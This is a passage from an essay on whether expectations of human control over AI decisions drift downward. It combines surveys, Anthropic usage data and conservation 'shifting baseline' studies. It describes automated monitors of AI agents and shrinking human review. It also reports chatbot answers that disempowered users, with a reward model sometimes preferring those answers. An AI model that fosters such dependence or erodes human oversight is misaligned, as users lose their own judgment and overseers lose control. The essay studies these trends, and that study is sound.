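| Hearing that computers could do the job | Before-and-after test by Kramer and colleagues | About an eighth of the length of the scale, minutes later |
| Using AI | Survey in *Adopting AI* | 6 to 10 per cent more support in three of four uses, with the cause unclear |
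| Being subject to an algorithm once | Randomised experiment by Raviv and Margalit | None detected, days later |
| Reading about AI's merits or risks | The same experiment | Up 12 points or down 8 on one of eight decisions, days later |
| Seeing a model make mistakes | Experiments by Dietvorst and co-authors | Down, even when the model was better |

People's beliefs about how well a system works affect their acceptance of it more reliably than contact alone does. The best-controlled effects are moderate, go in both directions, and lasted days in the one experiment that checked. This counts against the strong form of the ratchet argument, in which exposure alone raises acceptance. It counts less against a weaker form, in which people infer that a system works well because an institution uses it or because they see no mistakes. In that case, acceptance would rise with deployment unless someone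 published error rates, and the public could lower its expectations for reasons that seemed sound.

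## How attitudes and habits of delegation have moved since 2022

Experiments on contact with software don't show how the views of whole populations have changed. To find out, researchers need to ask comparable people the same question more than once, and few have done so. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. Most relied on surveys, but researchers measured different things, such as trust, acceptance or general opinion, and often used the terms interchangeably. People's answers also depended on what the AI was used for. Comparing a 2019 poll on trust in medical AI with a 2025 poll on acceptance of police AI would therefore not show whether attitudes had changed.

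### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

The survey of Swiss adults by Baumann and colleagues is an exception. They questioned 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of the seven decisions, then chose the level of human control they thought best for each. The table averages the answers over all seven decisions and leaves out the few people who said they did not know.

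| Question | Answer | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for AI to decide? | Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| | Rather unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| | Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| | Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| | Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Best level of human control? | Human-only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| | Human decision with AI help | 42.1% | 40.6% |
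| | AI decision with possible human intervention | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| | Fully autonomous | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Support for human-only decisions rose by more than 7 points, the opposite of what the ratchet argument predicts. Support for letting AI decide under human supervision fell by about half as much. Acceptance fell moderately, with the average rating implied by the answers going from about 2.77 in 2022 to 2.60 in 2023 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two-thirds of respondents still wanted people and AI to share the work in some way.

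Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. People with university degrees hardly changed their views, while people with less education became more critical.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys used separate samples, so the results can show that Swiss opinion shifted but not which individuals changed their minds. Each time, the survey company filled quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers so that education and political orientation also matched the population. A small part of the shift could also come from differences in who completed the survey. About 35 per cent of those who started it in 2022 dropped out or failed an attention check, compared with 28 per cent in 2023.

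Respondents may also have had a different kind of AI in mind the second time. Baumann and colleagues told everyone that AI meant software that learns from data, gave examples such as Alexa and Amazon's recommendations, and asked people to ignore science-fiction machines. Even so, someone who thought of a shopping website in 2022 may have thought of ChatGPT in 2023, when 96 per cent of respondents had heard of it and 45 per cent had tried it, though only 15 per cent used it regularly.

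The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI meanwhile tripled. Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical. That would fit the field experiment in which reading about AI changed opinions and being subject to an algorithm did not. But the survey has no group that missed the news, so it can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of using the chatbot.

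### Has the wariness lasted?

The Swiss survey stops in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked a similar but broader question since 2021. It asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and was still 50 per cent in 2025.

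This concern had barely moved by 2025, though some of it should have started to fade by then if people got used to AI as fast as the Americans in the Twitter study got used to unusual weather. New products and scandals kept arriving, however, so people may have been getting used to old worries while acquiring new ones. Pew's question is also about a feeling, and a person can be concerned about AI in general but not object to software settling a benefit claim.

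British opinion has moved in a similar direction on a different question. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. The share who chose laws and regulation rose from 62 per cent in their 2023 report to 72 per cent in their 2025 report. This is closer to a demand for control, but for control by lawmakers over AI companies, which people can want whether or not an officer reads each file.

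The Dutch AlgoSoc panel is better designed for studying such changes because it can follow individuals over time. It plans to survey a representative sample of the Dutch public six times in three years. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) analyses 3,915 people's answers to the first survey. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents agreed more that further automated decision-making in healthcare would be risky (4.8) than that it would be helpful (3.5) or fairer (3.1). Those who knew more about various forms of AI rated such decision-making as more helpful and fairer, but also as slightly riskier.

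One survey cannot show a trend. This one also mentions ChatGPT in its questions, so it does not record what the same people thought before chatbots became common. If their expectations had already shifted by then, later surveys will measure change from those shifted expectations, much as Pauly's fisheries scientists measured change in fish stocks from the start of their own careers.

### Age and generation

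In the Swiss data, attachment to human control does not rise steadily with age. We would expect it to if older people remembered more human control and were more attached to it as a result. In 2022, people aged 40 to 64 rated AI decisions 0.23 points lower than people under 40, after Baumann and colleagues controlled for education, gender and other characteristics. People aged 65 and over did not differ significantly from the youngest group in either year.

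By 2023 the gap between the middle and youngest groups had shrunk to 0.05 points and was no longer significant. A change of that size could be chance, since its standard error is about 0.12, although it looks as if younger people were becoming as sceptical as their elders. The middle group also wanted slightly more human control in both years. Biały and colleagues found in their wider review that the effects of personal characteristics such as age vary with the social context and the type of AI.

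Even a clear age difference would be hard to interpret. As with the fishing studies, a single survey can't separate the effects of age and generation, because everyone of the same age was born at about the same time. Repeating the survey lets researchers follow each generation as it ages, but events that affect everyone, such as ChatGPT's release, then become a third possible cause. The three effects can't be fully separated, because age is always the survey year minus the birth year.

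For example, suppose that surveys over many years always find support for human-only decisions to be half a percentage point higher for each extra year of age. People may simply become more attached to human decisions as they get older. But it could also be that each new birth year starts half a point lower than the one before, while a steady run of bad news about AI raises everyone's support by half a point a year. Both explanations fit every survey, because

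**−0.5 × birth year + 0.5 × survey year = 0.5 × age**

In the second case, younger generations do start with lower expectations of human control, but bad news hides the effect. If the news improved, average support would begin to fall. Stable survey results alone therefore can't rule out generational amnesia.

The problem is smaller over short periods. Between the two Swiss surveys everyone aged by about a year and a half, and very few people entered or left the adult population, so neither ageing nor generational change could have raised support for human-only decisions by 7 points. The rise must have come from something that happened between the surveys or from a difference between the samples.

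### Letting agents act without asking

Much of the detailed evidence on what people do comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use its products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including those with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approve, which lets it act without asking.

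People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Anthropic sees this as a sign that trust builds gradually, but notes that some users may only have been adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

Selection could also explain part of the rise. Anthropic counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Programmers who disliked handing over control may have stopped long before reaching that point, leaving the enthusiasts. To show that individuals changed, Anthropic would need to report how often the people who reached 750 sessions used auto-approve when they began.

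Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude but have shifted from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Engineers would call this a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

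Users interrupt Claude for several reasons, not only to correct it. Across all users, about 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow or doing too much. If the 32 per cent figure also holds for experienced users, they stepped in to correct or inform Claude in about 3 turns out of 100. That may be enough if they choose the right moments, but the data do not measure how many mistakes they missed.

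The longest Claude Code turns have also grown. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, so an influx of new users may temporarily reverse the trend.

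Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the argument for revision, assuming that the company judged success accurately.

Figures from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, are less reassuring. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of Claude's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Officers in the fictional benefits department did the reverse, keeping the complicated claims for themselves. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, but neither reason implies that complex tasks need less checking.

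Claude partly makes up for reduced human control by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When people rely on these questions to have a say, their control depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty.

A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. This suggests that programmers still set the objectives.

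Delegation has not risen everywhere. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business uses through its API followed an automated pattern, in which the user hands over a task, compared with about half of conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot website. In January 2026, it reported that collaborative use, in which people and Claude work on a task together, had risen to just over half of Claude.ai conversations. The higher rate of automation among businesses is weak evidence of what consumers expect, because a company that automates a process decides for everyone the process affects.

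### Handing over personal decisions

Programmers delegate tasks whose results they can often test. People who ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner cannot test the answer in the same way. *Who's in Charge?* looks for such cases in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto used Claude models to rate each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

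- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their own values, such as what to write to a partner.

The researchers measured potential for harm because it is rarely clear from a transcript what a person values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But that rate includes programming, which made up about 40 per cent of use and seldom raised these concerns. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm.

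In one pattern, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sent the reply word for word, and came back for the next instruction. Some later regretted it and told Claude that the message "wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. This figure is probably an underestimate, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell Claude.

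These rates come from a single week, so they cannot show a trend. To look for one, the researchers used conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The proportion with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025. The cause is uncertain. Different people may have started submitting ratings, or users may have begun to trust Claude with more personal matters.

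Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. In the floating-goal model, people's complaints correct a loss of control. Here their feedback could increase that loss if companies train chatbots to produce the answers users like. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to judge answers by how helpful, honest and harmless they were, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

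The ratings do not show that users had lowered their standards. Most users had asked for this kind of help, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. The classification is also rougher than it seems. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

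EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), an essay by a university teacher, describes students who began by asking AI to draft emails and ended up unable to say which ideas were their own. The teacher thinks the change is so gradual that most do not notice. The most disturbing cases, though, are students who knew they depended on AI and felt unable to stop. One said that writing without it made them feel "stupid". The essay gives no numbers, but these cases show that a habit can grow while the standard it breaks stays the same.

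### Who leads research at Anthropic

Habits of delegation have changed fastest in AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, Anthropic says that Claude "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

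Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February according to Mint, or 1 per cent in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. AI led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of it.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Staff may write about a task differently once they expect Claude to do most of it, which could change the ratings. An outside evaluator with access to the same records could check this. But the rise from almost nothing to a quarter within about six months is too large to be explained by wording alone.

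Supervision has changed too. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system reviews activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and passes about 50 of them on to people. Staff also supervise agents in their own work, so these are not the only human checks. But software now appears to decide most of what reaches a human reviewer, as the Department for Work and Pensions' model does with requests for advances. The Decoder reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a further reason to automate it.

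AI company staff are also unusual in having made their views public. Over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development, while their employers handed over more of that work to AI. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* recounts that Anthropic released the index days after its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown. Competition can explain this combination, though lowered expectations cannot, because a researcher who stops delegating falls behind colleagues who don't, and may therefore want a limit that binds everyone.

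### Whether words and habits are moving apart

The surveys and the usage data cover different people, decisions and years, so together they don't show that people demand more human control while giving more of it away. Swiss adults were judging whether software should release prisoners or refuse other people loans, while Claude Code's users were deciding whether to check each step of their own work. It is consistent for a programmer to let an agent edit files unsupervised and to think that only a judge should decide on parole.

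Average acceptance can also fall while the heaviest users become more accepting. In the second Swiss survey, 15 per cent of respondents used ChatGPT regularly. If, for illustration, these people had each moved half a point towards accepting AI decisions between the two surveys, and everyone else had moved 0.3 points away, the average would have fallen by 0.18 points, about the same as the fall that Baumann and colleagues observed. Average opinion would have turned against AI decisions while delegation grew, without anyone acting against their own stated views. Only the 2023 survey included questions about ChatGPT, so the data cannot show whether this happened.

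Some evidence suggests that users' standards follow their habits. In the three-wave survey described earlier, more participants came to think that using AI at work was not cheating. This shift, like the usage data, concerned people's own work, so the surveys and the usage data agree better than they first appear to. People seem to be relaxing their standards for tasks they delegate themselves, but not for decisions that institutions make about them.

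The three views make different predictions about what will happen next.

| View | Why stated standards and habits differ | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Standards have not yet caught up with habits | Acceptance rises, first among heavy users, then for decisions about other people, even where software performs badly |
| Resistance | Habits have gone further than people will tolerate | Standards hold or rise, and people demand limits or take tasks back |
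| Revision | People want different amounts of control over different decisions | Standards fall where software has proved reliable, and people delegate less after serious errors |

The Swiss and American surveys fit the resistance view best so far, because wariness rose as AI spread and has not faded, but they do not show that people acted on it. Programmers' delegation looks more like revision, though Anthropic's figures do not include what programmers did after a serious mistake. If experienced users return to approving each step after an agent deletes their files, and relax again only after it improves, they are judging performance, but the ratchet argument gains support if they keep auto-approve on regardless.

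Supporters of the ratchet view can say that evidence for it would take longer to appear because expectations need years to adjust. But the longer wariness stays at its 2023 level while people see more of AI, the slower that adjustment would have to be, and a rapid takeover provokes the most objections when expectations adjust slowly.

The Dutch panel could help distinguish between these explanations. Respondents to its first survey reported how often they used chatbots for health questions and what they thought of automated decisions in healthcare. If later surveys repeat both questions, researchers can see whether the same people who start using chatbots become more accepting, and which change comes first. The healthcare questions cover risk, helpfulness and fairness, but not how much human control people think they are owed. To measure that, the panel would need to add a question like Baumann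 and colleagues' choice between levels of control.

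## Whether historical records correct lowered expectations

A record of how decisions were made in earlier years could fill part of the gap left by surveys, such as the Dutch panel, that began after chatbots had become common. Some conservationists hope for more, because they think people who see how things used to be will stop treating the present as normal.

That hope combines several claims. Suppose a claimant reads that in 1997 officers decided every benefit claim. The record might change:

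- what the claimant believes about the past
- how much human control they regard as normal
- how much they want now
- what they will do to get it, such as paying, voting or complaining

A change in one of these may not lead to a change in the next. Many people know that doctors used to make house calls, for example, but few expect one. Any change could fade within days or last for years. A full record might even lower someone's standard, because it would include the officers' delays and mistakes.

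### Reconstructing a past state

Fisheries scientists reconstruct the past state of the sea from port records, skippers' logbooks, sediment layers and old photographs. The ecologist Loren McClenachan compared photographs of anglers' prize fish from the Florida Keys. The average fish in them weighed about 20 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007, while the price of a fishing trip hardly changed. People photograph the catches they are proud of, so the photographed fish are larger than those from an ordinary day's fishing. The comparison over time is still fair if people chose what to photograph in the same way throughout.

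Ear stones allow a much longer reconstruction. A fish's ear stone adds a thin layer of mineral every day and never reworks it, and the chemistry of each layer reflects the water the fish was swimming in. Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, used ear stones to trace 800 years in the behaviour of New Zealand snapper:

1. They collected 213 stones. Of these, 63 came from rubbish heaps that Māori communities left between the 13th and 18th centuries, 20 from commercial catches in 1975, and 130 from recreational fishers between 2016 and 2020.
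2. They ground each stone down to a thin slice that exposed its core, and counted the yearly rings to estimate the fish's age.
3. They moved a laser from the core to the edge and measured the chemical elements it released. This gave a history of the waters each fish had lived in.
4. They compared these histories with an algorithm that can match sequences running at different speeds.

Snapper once used estuaries more, but later shifted to saltier habitats. Lilkendey and colleagues link the change to New Zealand's industrialisation, when farmland grew from about 8 million hectares in 1870 to 17 million in 1911.

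The timing of the shift is less certain than the shift itself. Only five stones come from the 17th and 18th centuries, and none from between then and 1975, a period that includes all of industrialisation. The samples also come from different kinds of fishing. Māori communities caught and ate the oldest fish, and 38 of those 63 came from a single site. The 1975 fish came from commercial boats, with no exact location recorded, and the recent ones came from recreational fishers. If these groups fished in different places, that could account for part of the apparent change in the snapper.

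Archives on benefit decisions have similar gaps. Courts and newspapers preserve disputed claims and scandals, while departments routinely destroy ordinary files. A historian who relied on the surviving records would mostly see officers' worst decisions and might set the baseline for human decisions too low.

A reconstruction can also show that people have lost less than they thought. Jones describes researchers who combined hunting records with a population model to estimate how many Antarctic fur seals lived on South Georgia before hunting began. They concluded that the present population is about the same size as it was then.

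### What people would pay for a coral reef

The best-known evidence that baselines affect what people want comes from *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation* (McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 422 residents of Okinawa, Japan. The researchers asked how coral, fish and other features of the local reefs had changed over ten years. Participants then chose repeatedly between three futures. Two had protected areas and restrictions on coastal building, and cost 100 to 1,000 yen a month. The third was free, but fish catches and coral would fall by 15 per cent and coastal development would grow by 15 per cent.

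The researchers used these choices to estimate how much people would pay each year for a scheme that improved all three outcomes by 30 per cent. The estimate was about $257 for the 67 per cent of participants who reported a decline in the reefs' health, and about $103 for the rest.

McClenachan and colleagues suggest that loss aversion could explain the gap. Suppose coral cover has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent and a scheme would bring it back to 55. Someone whose reference point is 60 sees the loss shrink by 15 points, while someone whose reference point is 40 sees a gain of 15 points. If losses count twice as much as gains, the scheme is worth twice as much to the person who knows about the decline. If so, a historical record could raise support without changing how much anyone cares about coral.

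The data only partly fit this explanation. The published coefficients imply that over nine-tenths of the gap came from greater support for having a protected area, regardless of what it achieved. People who had seen a decline also valued extra coral more, but that difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The simplest alternative is that people who care about the sea both notice its decline and want to protect it.

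The dollar figures are also uncertain. The highest price offered was 1,000 yen a month, or about $100 a year, so the $257 estimate is an extrapolation to more than twice that amount. Participants saw no historical records, and the researchers did not check their memories against measurements of the reefs. The result shows that people who perceived decline also tended to support action, but it does not show that information about decline produces support.

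### Conversation, contact and virtual reality

Conservationists often recommend that older people tell younger ones what they remember. Jones describes a study of 300 adults in 13 Bolivian villages, in which older people recognised more long-term change than younger hunters did. The researchers attributed the gap to a lack of communication between generations, but that explanation does not show that more conversation would close it. The communities studied along the Yangtze in China had strong ties between generations, yet younger people there were still less likely than older people to recognise a picture of the baiji, a river dolphin that has probably died out.

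Participants in the British survey of ten bird species reported learning about population trends from personal experience or from books, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). This suggests that books may help young people acquire a baseline they never lived through, but people who already like birds are also more likely to read about them.

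Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, compared people's perceptions with local records in Harbin, China. The records show that the river there had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The 2020 count is 30 higher than in 2000 but 15 lower than in the 1970s, so an accurate record can show either a gain or a loss, depending on the starting year.

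Among the 1,018 people who completed an online survey, those who relied on television and other media for environmental information tended to have less accurate perceptions. People interested in local nature who spent longer on each visit tended to understand it better, although contact with nature alone did not improve understanding in most cases. Gao and colleagues did not assign people to watch television or visit wetlands, so the results could reflect existing differences between the people who chose to do each.

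The psychologists Siegmar Otto and Pamela Pensini compared knowledge with contact more directly in 2017, in a survey of 255 schoolchildren. The children's sense of connection to nature accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in their environmental behaviour, while their environmental knowledge accounted for only 2 per cent. The children reported both their connection to nature and their behaviour themselves, which may have inflated the link between the two. The survey measured knowledge of the environment in general, not of its past.

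Soga and Gaston argue that restoring nature, even in one place, is the most direct remedy, because it gives people their own memories of a better state. The equivalent for human control would be a benefit office where officers still decided every claim. Claimants who used it could compare it with the software from experience, which they could not do with a historical record.

Soga and Gaston suggest that where restoration is impossible, virtual reality might make information about the past more effective. In *Immersive landscapes*, Chandler, Richards and colleagues (2021) modelled a woodland in its reference condition, the state that managers use for comparison, so that policymakers and land managers could experience it. A vivid scene may be more memorable than a chart, but viewers could mistake the designers' guesses for facts. Experiments with historical virtual reality have mostly measured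 interest, enjoyment and emotion rather than what viewers regard as normal.

### Showing change as yes or no

How a record presents the past also matters, and randomised experiments have tested this. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told American participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trends were equally strong. The table shows the average ratings of the 766 people whose answers they kept.

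| Rating from 1 to 10 | Saw temperatures | Saw whether the lake froze |
|---|---|---|
| How much climate change has affected the town | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| How much the temperature has changed | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| How much the frequency of freezing has changed | 6.4 | 7.5 |

The summary of the published version, *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025), gives the first difference as 0.40 standard deviations. At that size, someone who saw the freezing record would give a higher rating than someone who saw the temperatures about 61 per cent of the time. People who saw the freezing record even thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures did. The effect appeared again in a replication, in a version with a trend line through the temperatures, and in an experiment with five real lakes. The researchers chose those lakes because they had the strongest trends, so the effect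 might be smaller for a typical lake.

In a further experiment, 73 per cent of those who saw the freezing record thought that the data changed suddenly at some point, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. The underlying change was gradual in both. Liu and colleagues used a statistical model to show that this mistake is natural. When temperatures rise gradually, an observer can attribute much of the movement to ordinary variation between winters. A record that lists each winter only as "froze" or "did not freeze" doesn't show this variation, so a change in the odds of freezing looks like a jump.

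This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a baseline, because the format works partly by giving people a false impression of sudden change. It would mislead them if the officers' share of decisions had fallen slowly, but it would be accurate if a department had switched to software on a particular day, as departments sometimes do.

The experiments show that people judged the change as more serious when they saw the record in one format rather than another. They don't show whether either format works better than no record, because every participant saw a record. They also didn't measure what kind of winter people considered normal. Each experiment took about two minutes, with no follow-up.

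### How long the effect lasts

Soga and Gaston warn that the effect of providing environmental information is often "limited and short lived", and cite Otto and Pensini. But Otto and Pensini's study supports "limited" much better than "short lived", because they questioned the children only once and so could not test whether the effect faded.

Some effects last for a while. In Raviv and Margalit's field experiment, comments about AI still influenced opinions several days after people had read them. Zoo and aquarium visitors surveyed at least two years after their visit had kept their improved understanding of biodiversity. Only 161 people answered, though, and those who answer a survey so long after a visit are probably among the keenest. Neither study showed people what things were like in the past.

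A record that people see every year might work much better than one they see once. Suppose that human control has fallen from 100 to 50 and that people's expectations have fallen with it. Suppose also that expectations drift back to the actual level with an adjustment time of 5 years, and that each showing of a record of the original level closes a quarter of the gap between expectations and 100. A single showing lifts expectations to 62.5, and after five years they have sunk to about 55. If people see the record every year, expectations eventually move between about 77 and 82. These numbers are invented, but if repeated showings work this way, experiments with a single showing could underestimate the effect of regular publication. People might also stop paying attention to a record they see every year, which would reduce its effect.

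Neither Soga and Gaston's review nor Jones's review of remedies describes an experiment that randomly gave some people a historical record and then measured their baseline. Jones ends by asking researchers to compare written accounts, photographs and conversation. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run for benefit decisions. Researchers could divide people at random into three groups:

- One reads how officers used to decide claims.
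- One reads the same account with figures on delays and errors, for officers and for software.
- One reads about an unrelated subject.

All participants would then say how claims used to work, which of the four levels of human control they consider normal, and which they want. They could also choose to give part of their fee to a group that campaigns for human review. If the account without the figures raised people's standards but the account with the figures did not, this would support the view that lowering expectations can be reasonable. If both accounts raised people's standards, forgetting or ignorance would be the better explanation.

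The researchers would need to ask again months later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, like the one Liu and colleagues found, they would need about 100 people per group. If half of the effect had faded by the follow-up, they would need about 400 per group, or about 800 per group at the start if half of the participants dropped out.

### A yearly record for one decision

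A record of human control has to exist before anyone can show it to people. The British government launched a standard for publishing records of the algorithms it uses in 2021, and in 2024 it said that departments would have to follow it. The published record for the Department for Work and Pensions' advances model describes how the model works and what staff do, but it is not a yearly log. A useful log would have four measures:

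- **Level of human control.** Requests that the model refers and those it does not need separate lines, because people may handle them differently.
- **Share reviewed.** This should count only the requests for which a person looked at the evidence, not those that someone approved in bulk.
- **Reversal rate.** This is the share of reviewed requests in which the person departed from the software's result. The advances model only refers requests, so the nearest equivalent is the share of referred requests that the employee approves.
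- **Staff able to decide unaided.** The department could ask staff to decide a few old requests each year without the software, and count those who reach a set standard.

The next table is an invented log for a department with a million requests a year, whose software begins by advising and later decides.

| Year | Level of human control | Share a person reviewed | Reversal rate | Staff able to decide unaided |
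|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-only | 100% | Not applicable | 500 |
| 3 | Human decision with AI help | 100% | 12% | 450 |
| 5 | Human decision with AI help | 100% | 4% | 300 |
| 7 | AI decision with possible human intervention | 100% | 2% | 150 |
| 9 | Between that level and fully autonomous | 20% | 6% | 60 |

The level does not change between years 3 and 5, but the number of capable staff falls by a third. If each can decide 4,400 requests a year, the department needs 227 of them to handle every request without software. The number falls below that between years 5 and 7, so the department can no longer return to human-only decisions, even though people still review every request. The log could record this as the answer to a yes-or-no question: "Could staff decide every request without the software?" The sudden change in the answer would be real, because the department either has enough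 staff or does not.

The reversal rate triples between years 7 and 9, but the number of requests that people correct falls from 20,000 to 12,000 because they review only a fifth of requests. The fall in the rate from 12 to 4 per cent between years 3 and 5 is harder to interpret, because the software may have improved or employees may have stopped checking it properly.

The department could find out by having experienced staff decide a random sample of requests without seeing the software's result. If their decisions differ from the software's in 4 per cent of cases, the ordinary reviewers are probably catching nearly all of its mistakes. If they differ in 12 per cent, the reviewers are catching about a third. A sample of 1,000 requests would be large enough to tell these situations apart.

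### What registers leave out

Departments following the British standard describe human review, how much a tool is used and how people can appeal. These descriptions are enough to place most tools roughly on the four-level scale. The standard does not include the yearly figures in the invented log, some of which would be impossible to reconstruct later.

| Measure | In the register now | Possible to recover in ten years? |
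|---|---|---|
| Level of human control | Yes, as a description | Yes, if an archive keeps every version of the entry |
| Share reviewed | Not as a yearly figure | Only if case logs survive |
| Reversal rate | Not as a yearly figure | Only if the system stored the software's result beside the final one |
| Staff able to decide unaided | No, though it covers training | No, because staff lists show who worked there but not what they could do |
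| How people decided before the software | At most in outline | Partly, from old manuals, staffing figures and interviews |
| What claimants thought they were due | No | No |

The most serious omission is the period before the software, because a register of algorithms covers a decision only once an algorithm is involved. Its first entry therefore already describes a reduced level of human control, and a reader who measures later changes from that entry will repeat the mistake Pauly described among fisheries scientists. The department could avoid this by recording how officers make a decision for a year or two before introducing software. For systems already in use, it could interview the officers who did the work, though some will remember the old process as better than it was.

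Routine deletion is easier to deal with. Departments have good reasons to delete personal files, but they can calculate the yearly totals first and keep those.

Registers also include only what departments choose or are required to disclose, and they can leave out details that might help fraudsters. An internal check of the advances model had found that it treated people differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this in December 2024, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the documents through a freedom of information request. Archives that depend on such requests hold the most information about systems that had already attracted suspicion.

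The department would need to survey claimants' expectations at the time. Each year it could ask a sample of people, in the same words, which level of human control they think a request for an advance should have. Someone asked in 2036 what they expected in 2026 would have to answer from memory, and their memory might have adjusted too.

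## Whether fixed standards and best-performance benchmarks hold

A yearly log can show that a standard has fallen, but it can't prevent the fall. Meadows proposed two remedies for drifting goals: an absolute standard and a benchmark set by the best result so far. In her column, she admitted that an absolute goal means living with a gap between what is and what one wants, "however painful it might be". In *System Traps . . . and Opportunities*, a chapter of *Thinking in Systems*, she preferred the benchmark because the same feedback loop that drags a floating goal down can then pull it up.

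Both remedies assume that people will keep using a standard they repeatedly miss. But her own examples of drift include goals that somebody once declared firm.

### The remedies in the floating-goal model

In the floating-goal model, the goal moves towards recent performance. Suppose that it moves instead towards a mixture of performance, P, and a fixed standard, A:

**wA + (1 − w)P**

Here w is the weight people give to the standard, from 0 (the goal floats freely) to 1 (the goal is fixed). For benefit claims, the standard A might be a legal right to an officer's decision. Then w would be high if people judged the department by that right, and low if they judged it mostly by what it did last year.

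Performance stops falling when the shortfall is large enough for managers to offset the downward pressure, which happens at a shortfall of d/k. The goal lies a fraction w of the way from performance up to the standard, so the shortfall is also w(A − P). Performance therefore settles at

**A − d/(wk)**

The table uses the same invented numbers as before (k = 0.2, d = 1, T = 5) and a standard of 100.

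| Year | Fixed goal (w = 1) | w = 0.25 | w = 0.1 | Floating goal (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 95.1 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 88.8 |
| 40 | 95.0 | 86.4 | 82.3 | 78.8 |
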